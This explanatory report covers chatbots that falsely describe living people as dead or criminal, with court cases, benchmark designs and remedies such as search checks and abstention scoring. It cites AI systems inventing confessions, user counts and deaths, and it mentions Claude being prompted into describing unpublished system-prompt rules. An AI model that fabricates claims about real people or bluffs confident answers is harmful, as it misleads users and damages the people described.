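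Delaware law is more favourable to plaintiffs, who need to show only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the recipient believed it. Google argued that its warnings made belief unreasonable, but it had not established which warnings users saw, so the judge left the question open. The federal judge in Illinois also left it open, treating the presence of a warning as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

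#### What the company knew

American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT for research while knowing that it could make things up. The Georgia court rejected this argument because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

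Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, had warned Google repeatedly. He complained on X in 2023 about statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit covers 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they mentioned. But a Delaware complaint needs only to describe a possible case, and it was possible that the right people at Google had known and done nothing.

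A dated written complaint could therefore be valuable evidence for someone whom a chatbot keeps describing as a dead criminal. Barry's report through Google's feedback form might serve the same purpose, although a company could argue that nobody responsible for the system had read it.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. The judge refused to discount these admissions before the parties had exchanged evidence, and stressed that the facts might look different afterwards. A language model can generate a precise number of users, or a confession, without any record to support it, as ChatGPT apparently did with the supposed reports of Polanco's death.

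The ruling also left open the most basic question, whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. Google's three arguments for dismissal did not include Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Claims Journal (2026) wrote that the judge "punted" on the novel issues, as judges do in most rulings at this early stage.

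James Keene's case also depends on what Google did after he complained. Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that he first contacted Google in May 2025 and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 lists further false statements from June, July and September 2026. According to one, he was serving a life sentence in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The FBI had sent Keene to befriend a suspected serial killer in prison, and the life sentence is probably that man's. If so, Google's system confused Keene with someone from the same story, whereas it had confused Barry with someone of the same name.

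#### Whose statement an AI Overview is

The operator of a search engine that only lists links can argue that other people wrote the pages. The Munich court rejected that defence for Google's AI Overviews on 28 May 2026. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the overview then answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publishers with other companies.

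According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court found that Google's AI Overview had combined material from several sources in a structure that none of them had, which made it an independent answer. A search on 10 February 2026 produced a similar response after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the court disagreed and called the overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content." The injunction carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

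This reasoning would fit Barry's situation, since his overview also merged two subjects. But the Munich case concerned an accusation of dishonesty, so it does not settle whether a neutral error, such as a false report of death, would be enough. The decision is also not final. UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes it as a preliminary ruling with a temporary injunction, and Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google would appeal.

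#### Financial loss

Wolf River Electric has unusually concrete evidence of harm. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports the company's account that former customers said they cancelled because they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a suit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Reason's legal blog (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger because of the economic losses.

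So far the courts have decided only where the case should be heard. Google tried to move it to federal court, but a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the company had acted too late. According to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026), a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages had already alerted Google that a federal court could hear the case.

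The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million over an AI Overview that described him as a sex offender. Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* reports that he has withdrawn the suit, so it will not produce a ruling on how Ontario law treats AI summaries.

### Documented harms and feared ones

Wolf River's cancelled contracts show that people act on Google's AI-generated claims about a business, but not that anyone has lost work because of a chatbot's false report of their death. Polanco kept his podcast and Barry kept his column. The nearest example is Decker, who says a newspaper was part of the reason she lost her job. The danger is plausible for freelancers, because prospective clients may look them up once and move on. These clients would have no reason to write to someone they believe is dead, so the freelancer might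 never find out. The absence of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that the harm is rare.

Errors in official records such as the Death Master File have frozen payments in well-documented cases, but no known case began with a chatbot. One could begin that way if an employee of a bank or agency relied on an AI answer and reported the death without the usual paperwork, such as a death certificate.

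There is some evidence of distress, mostly mild, such as Hanff's long search for his own obituary. Starbuck says he fears an attack on his family, but his fear comes from false accusations of violent and sexual crimes, and he had also received death threats. Published cases rarely include relatives' accounts. Decker's mother and son alleged "extreme embarrassment and humiliation and anxiety", but no comparable account from the family of someone a chatbot declared dead seems to be widely known.

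Time spent on corrections is the best-documented harm. Barry needed several rounds of feedback over an error that he could have disproved with a phone call. He was able to write a column about the experience, a benefit most people would not have.

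## Testing for false death claims and preventing them

To judge a remedy for false death claims, we need to know how often models make them, but most tests that involve deaths can't detect them. Mazur asked GPT-4 Turbo only about celebrities who had died, and Pęzik and colleagues ask about the death of Adan Canto, which is also real. A model that described every living actor as dead would lose no points on such questions.

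Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested eight models with web search on direct questions such as "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" Everyone in this part of the test had died between February and June 2026, and a reply counted as correct only if it stated the death, so a program that always printed "dead" would score 100 percent. Tests of biographical detail also include few living people. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of especially important biographies, of whom 1,539 have a date of death, so at most about 6 percent can be alive.

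### Martin Monperrus checks his own biography

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested models on a living person, himself, a software researcher who is not widely known. He sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" between April 2025 and February 2026, then checked every statement against what he knew of his own life. He reports 29 models in his summary but lists 33 in the full results.

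| Errors found | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1–2 | 6 | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 |
| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro preview, Grok-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 7–9 | 6 | GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | GPT-OSS-20B |

The invented details included a wrong birth year (1978 instead of 1981), universities where he had never worked, research grants he had not won and software he had not written. His published list of errors does not include a false claim that he had died.

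That is mildly encouraging, but if every answer about him had the same independent chance of containing a false death claim, 33 answers without one would still be compatible with a rate as high as almost 9 percent. Models were also unlikely to claim that Monperrus had died, because he was in his forties, had no known namesakes, and worked in a field where most biographies are staff pages written in the present tense.

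Some models may have avoided errors by writing less. At least six of the 13 error-free models used phrases such as "I don't have", and the shortest answer, from GPT-5-nano, contained no errors. GPT-OSS-20B wrote about eight times as much and made the most mistakes. Saying little about an unfamiliar person is good behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model knows the facts. Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, while the later Gemini 3 Pro preview made four.

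### Tests that include living people

No published benchmark seems to report how often current chatbots describe living people as dead when users ask ordinary questions. Bai and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether people were dead or alive, and the model always answered correctly outside role-play. But an open question such as "Who is X?" gives a model far more opportunity to invent a death than a direct question does.

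The competition on places of death is still the closest substitute, since about 40 of its 100 people were alive. Khalil and Mourad report an average precision of 0.900 and an average recall of 0.630. If a blank answer counts as fully precise, their system named the right city for about 23 of the 60 dead and a wrong city for about 10 people, up to six of whom were alive. On that assumption, up to 18 percent of the roughly 33 people to whom it assigned a city of death were alive. The prompt mentioned death, so ordinary questions might produce a lower figure.

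### What a sound test would need

Researchers could take names and dates from Wikidata, as Phukan and colleagues did, but include living people and match them with dead ones.

| Part of the test | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Living and dead people with the same years of birth | Information about a death from a guess based on age |
| Equal Wikipedia page views, counted before the deaths | Errors about deaths from errors about obscure people |
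| People with a dead namesake and people without one | Same-name confusion from pure invention |
| "Who is X?", "Is X alive?" and "How did X die?" | The effects of the genre and of presuppositions |
| The same questions with search on and off | Errors of memory from errors of retrieval |

Testers need to use page views from before the deaths because more people read a person's article after they die. Wikidata also leaves out many of the people at greatest risk, such as local reporters. Volunteers could fill that gap by checking their own biographies, as Monperrus did.

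The results should include the false death rate, which is the share of living people whom the model describes as dead, and the false life rate, which is the share of dead people whom it describes as alive. They should also count "I don't know" answers separately, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero on both rates.

Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If a model produces false death claims for 0.5 percent of living people, a test of 200 living people has a 37 percent chance of finding no such claims. Estimating that rate to within 0.15 percentage points requires testing about 8,500 people.

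With that many answers, a language model would have to check most of them. The automatic judge that Phukan and colleagues used agreed with a human on 198 of 200 answers to direct questions about deaths. But even if a judge wrongly marked only 1 percent of 9,000 correct answers as false deaths, it would add 90 spurious cases to 45 real ones. People should therefore read every answer the judge marks as a death. They should also check that the person is still alive, because if 1.5 percent of the people in such a test die each year, about 11 of 9,000 will die during a month of testing.

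### Why a low error rate can still mislead users

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are alive and 1,000 are dead. It wrongly reports 45 of the living (0.5 percent) as dead and correctly reports 980 of the deaths. Of its 1,025 death claims, 45, or 4.4 percent, are false.

The 0.5 percent figure matters to living people who worry that a model will say they are dead, while the 4.4 percent figure matters to users who have just read that someone died. The second figure depends heavily on whom people ask about.

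| Living people | Dead people | False death claims | True death claims | Share of death claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 4,900 | 0.5% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 980 | 4.4% |
| 9,900 | 100 | about 50 | 98 | about 34% |

The chatbot is equally accurate in all three rows. A benchmark with equal numbers of living and dead people would make its death claims look very reliable. But an employer who uses it to look up job applicants, nearly all of them alive, could find that a third of the deaths it reports are false. Published results should give both error rates so that readers can work out what share of reported deaths would be false in their own case.

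### Which causes the remedies address

Apart from blocking a name, no remedy covers every cause of false death claims, and several create new risks.

| Remedy | Causes it addresses | Main cost or new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Searching before stating a death | Genre prior, thin knowledge, training cutoff | Namesakes and false pages |
| Rewarding abstention | Genre prior, thin knowledge, presuppositions | Fewer answers about real deaths |
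| Checking a structured record | The same causes as search, and some false pages | Missing or vandalised entries |
| Identifying the right namesake | Same-name confusion | Extra searches or questions |
| Requiring reliable or multiple sources | False pages | Missed deaths of little-known people |
| Editing stored facts | False reports that a model has learned | Facts that go out of date |
| Blocking a name | All causes, for that name only | No answers about anyone with the name |

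### Searching before stating a death

A chatbot with web search can use current evidence instead of guessing from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested models on recent news in general and found that their accuracy dropped by 17.0 to 74.5 percentage points without web search. However, *LiveSearchBench* (2025) found that retrieval only partly makes up for models' lower accuracy on facts newer than their training data.

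A search can only help if the system runs one. To test whether it does, Phukan and colleagues paired each direct question with a request for recommendations that didn't name the dead person. For example, they asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book. Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, would have been an obvious choice. The researchers kept a request only if the model had recommended the person in all three attempts without search. If the model left the person out once it could search, it had probably found news of the death.

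| Model, with its own search tool and high reasoning effort | Correct when asked directly | Correct on recommendation requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% |

In most setups, at least three quarters of the failures on requests involving deaths occurred because the model ran no relevant search. The models were better at checking whether someone still held a public office. Phukan and colleagues suggest this is because officeholders change routinely.

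A general instruction to search wasn't enough. The researchers used the same setup for every model, giving it the date and its cutoff and telling it to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search for 68 percent of the recommendation requests. When it ran at least two searches, it was right 79 percent of the time. More reasoning helped mostly because the models searched more, which is slow and expensive. At high effort, GPT-5.4 reached 94.5 percent in this setup, with a median of 16 searches per request.

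All these failures treated dead people as living. False death claims should be easier to catch because they state the death, whereas a recommendation only implies that someone is alive. A system could scan each draft for words such as "died", "late" or "passed away" and search for confirmation before showing the answer. Most answers mention no recent death, so it would rarely need to search. This check would have caught Tony Polanco's invented death if the search had returned his current profiles. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a check.

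### What Anthropic's published prompts say about deaths

Anthropic publishes the core of the system prompt for its Claude apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, contains no rule about deaths. The closest instruction covers any name, figure or fact for which Claude has no real basis: "Claude says it doesn't know rather than guessing." For events after the cutoff, Claude is supposed to neither confirm nor deny what it can't verify without a search. The prompt's example of information that may have changed is who holds an office.

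The passages on the cutoff in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 do not mention deaths either, nor do those Anthropic published for Opus 4.5. They tell Claude to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after the cutoff when search is off. A model that followed this rule would not insist, as ChatGPT did, that Dick Cheney was alive, or supply a cause of death when a user wrongly assumed that someone had recently died.

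The published prompt is incomplete, though. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude about a feature the published prompt doesn't mention. Claude replied that its instructions continue in further blocks, including some on web search. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Claude described detailed rules that aren't in the published prompt.

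An unofficial page, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* (2026), reproduces an unconfirmed leak of a rule requiring Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world. The rule would cover whether someone is alive, but its examples concern jobs, prices, laws and products. Models already check jobs more readily than deaths, so a rule that named deaths might work better, though this is a guess.

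Developers can also write individual events into a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells the model that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June, after Opus 5's training data ended, and instructs it not to deny this. The same method could correct a false claim about one very famous person, but it could not cover deaths in general because there are too many. Phukan and colleagues collected 2,078 from Wikidata for a period of about five months.

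### Rewarding "I don't know"

When a model has no evidence of a death and can't search, it should abstain. Ordinary tests discourage this because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank. Kalai and colleagues propose that test makers choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and score each answer as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

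With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only when p is greater than 0.9, so the model does best to answer when it is more than 90 percent sure and to abstain otherwise. (For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score in an ordinary test | Expected score with t = 0.9 |
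|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | −8.6 |
| 69% | 0.69 | −2.1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

If a death is equally likely to have occurred in any of 24 months, a guess at the month has about a 4 percent chance of being right. Guessing slightly raises the expected score on an ordinary test but greatly lowers it under the new rule. A man last recorded alive on his 90th birthday has roughly a 69 percent chance of being alive two years later. For him, "alive" has a higher expected score than "I don't know" on an ordinary test, but a lower one under the new rule. A 41-year-old has over a 99 percent chance of surviving two years, so a model without other information could still answer "alive".

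Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for confabulation won't change much while the leading benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They want test makers to add a penalty for wrong answers to established benchmarks. The penalty would also matter for chatbots with search, because under ordinary scoring, guessing can still raise the score when a search finds nothing.

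The mathematics is simple and convincing, but Kalai and colleagues don't report training a model under the rule. The rule also helps only if the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate. A model that gives an invented death a probability of 95 percent would still state it under the rule. Biographies are also harder to grade because they contain dozens of facts. A grader would have to score each fact separately, or a short false sentence about a death could go unnoticed among many correct details.

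#### How a system could detect a guess

A system needs some sign that a particular statement is a guess. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probabilities of individual words provide one. The researchers labelled 18,785 short pieces of text from 157 ChatGPT biographies and found that 15 percent were false. Numbers, including years, had one of the highest error rates, at 36.2 percent.

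Flagging improbable words worked poorly. With Llama 3 8B, only 18 percent of the flagged pieces were false, hardly better than flagging at random. The best method gave more weight to names and other key words and accounted for uncertainty about earlier text. It found 66 percent of the false pieces, but 62 percent of its flags were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the biographies but other models calculated the scores, so ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been more informative.

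Asking the model many times is more promising but takes more computation. Khalil and Mourad sampled up to 144 short completions to decide whether and where one person had died. Abstaining also hid correct answers. Across their six tasks, about 28 percent of the blank answers were for questions that had an answer.

When a model is unsure, it can also give a less precise answer, such as the decade of a death instead of the day. This works for people who have certainly died, like the philosophers whose dates Boudourides checked, but not for living people, because "she died in the 2020s" is just as false as an exact date.

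### Checking a record and finding the right person

Wikidata gives each person a separate identifier and has a field for the date of death. A chatbot could look up the person before saying they have died and, if the field is empty, require other strong evidence. A lookup takes fewer resources than several web searches, and it gives the model a date instead of a passage to interpret.

An empty date-of-death field can mean that the person is alive, but it can also mean that no editor has added the death yet or that nobody knows the date. Many people have no entry, so the lookup provides no information about them. Records can also be wrong, like the one behind Google's false date of death for Sam Altman. A sensible system would check any date that editors had added in the past day or two against a second source.

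The lookup also fails if the system picks the wrong person. Researchers usually avoid this problem by including identifying details in their questions. Mazur supplied dates of birth, and Phukan and colleagues added descriptions such as "the British computer scientist", but ordinary users often type only a name, without such details.

Before saying that someone has died, a chatbot could check that at least one distinguishing detail in the source, such as year of birth, occupation or home town, matches that person. If the birth years of people with the same name were spread evenly over 50 years, a namesake would have the same birth year only 2 percent of the time. Checking the year would then catch nearly all mix-ups between namesakes, but only where the source gives a year of birth or an age. Checking the occupation would have been enough to distinguish Dave Barry the columnist from the Boston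 activist.

When the details don't show which person the user means, the chatbot can ask or describe both people, as Perplexity did for Adam Engst. This makes answers longer, but it keeps the chatbot from assuming the user means the more famous one.

### Requiring reliable or multiple sources

Careful news organisations usually try to confirm a death with the family, a representative or an official before they report it. A chatbot could approximate this by accepting a report of a death only if it comes from a reliable outlet or from two independent sources. This rule would have stopped the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

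It is hard to tell whether two sources are independent, because genuine news sites copy from one another just as fake obituary sites do. A system could compare the articles' wording, publication dates and named sources, but this takes longer than counting the pages that report the death.

The rule is also unfair to people with little coverage. Dozens of newspapers will report a famous singer's death within an hour, but the only report of a retired teacher's death may be a funeral home's online notice, which may still be accurate. Systems could accept one such notice if it matches the person's age and town, while requiring much more evidence for a president's death.

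### Editing a model's stored facts

Developers could try to change what a model has stored about one person without retraining the model. ROME, an editing method from 2022, treats part of a middle layer as a lookup table, in which the internal representation of a name retrieves facts about that person. ROME changes the weights so that the same name retrieves a different fact.

Editing a stored fact might work when a model has learned a specific false report, but it is much less suited to an invented death. ChatGPT gave changing dates for Polanco's supposed death, which suggests that the model had no stored date to correct. An editor could instead add "Tony Polanco is alive", but the model would still tend to invent deaths for other journalists it knows little about.

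The added fact would also go out of date. If developers strengthened "she is alive" in a model and she died a year later, the edit could make the model more likely to deny her death. Unlike an edit to someone's profession, which usually stays correct, this one would need maintenance for as long as the model is in use. Edits can also disturb other facts or fail to carry over to related questions, and the risk grows with the number of edits. For a single complaint, it would be safer to have the chatbot check a current record before answering.

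### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Several other names caused the same error, including Brian Hood, an Australian politician, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. Both had publicly objected to false accusations in ChatGPT's answers. The abrupt errors suggest that a filter checked the text separately from the model, but OpenAI did not explain the errors in detail.

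A block like this prevents false death claims about the person, whatever their cause. It can take effect at once, and a company that can't correct the underlying model may find it attractive when someone demands accuracy under European data protection law. It is also the crudest remedy, because a chatbot that can't write a journalist's name can't recommend her articles or confirm that she is alive, and the block also affects everyone who shares her name.

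A narrower filter could detect the person's name alongside a claim of death, then trigger a search or remove the sentence. The model could still name the person and give accurate details of their career. But the filter would have to recognise many ways of reporting a death, and someone would have to turn it off when the person really died.

### How caution produces false life claims

Any remedy that makes a model less likely to say that someone has died can also make it miss real deaths. The example below uses the same 9,000 living and 1,000 dead people as before, with invented figures for the two stricter rules.

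| Rule | False death claims | Deaths recognised | Deaths missed | Share of death claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra check | 45 | 980 | 20 | 4.4% |
| One reliable source | 15 | 930 | 70 | 1.6% |
| Two independent sources | 5 | 800 | 200 | 0.6% |

Requiring one reliable source prevents 30 false death claims but misses 50 more real deaths. That may be worthwhile, since a false death claim can alarm a family or lead to someone losing work. Requiring a second source prevents only 10 more false claims and misses another 130 real deaths. It would be worthwhile only if one false death claim did more harm than 13 missed deaths.

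When a chatbot misses a real death, the harm depends on what it writes instead. If it treats every unconfirmed death as false, it will wrongly say that the person is alive, as Grok did when it posted that Val Kilmer's death was a hoax. If it writes "I found no reliable report of his death as of today", the answer is accurate even if the man has died but no source it trusts has reported it yet. This wording also gives the user a reason to check again later.

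Test makers would need to give answers that express uncertainty their own category. In their direct questions, Phukan and colleagues marked these answers wrong, just like answers that said the person was alive. This suits their purpose, because every death in the test was easy to find. In a test that also included hard cases, the same scoring would push developers towards models that guess.
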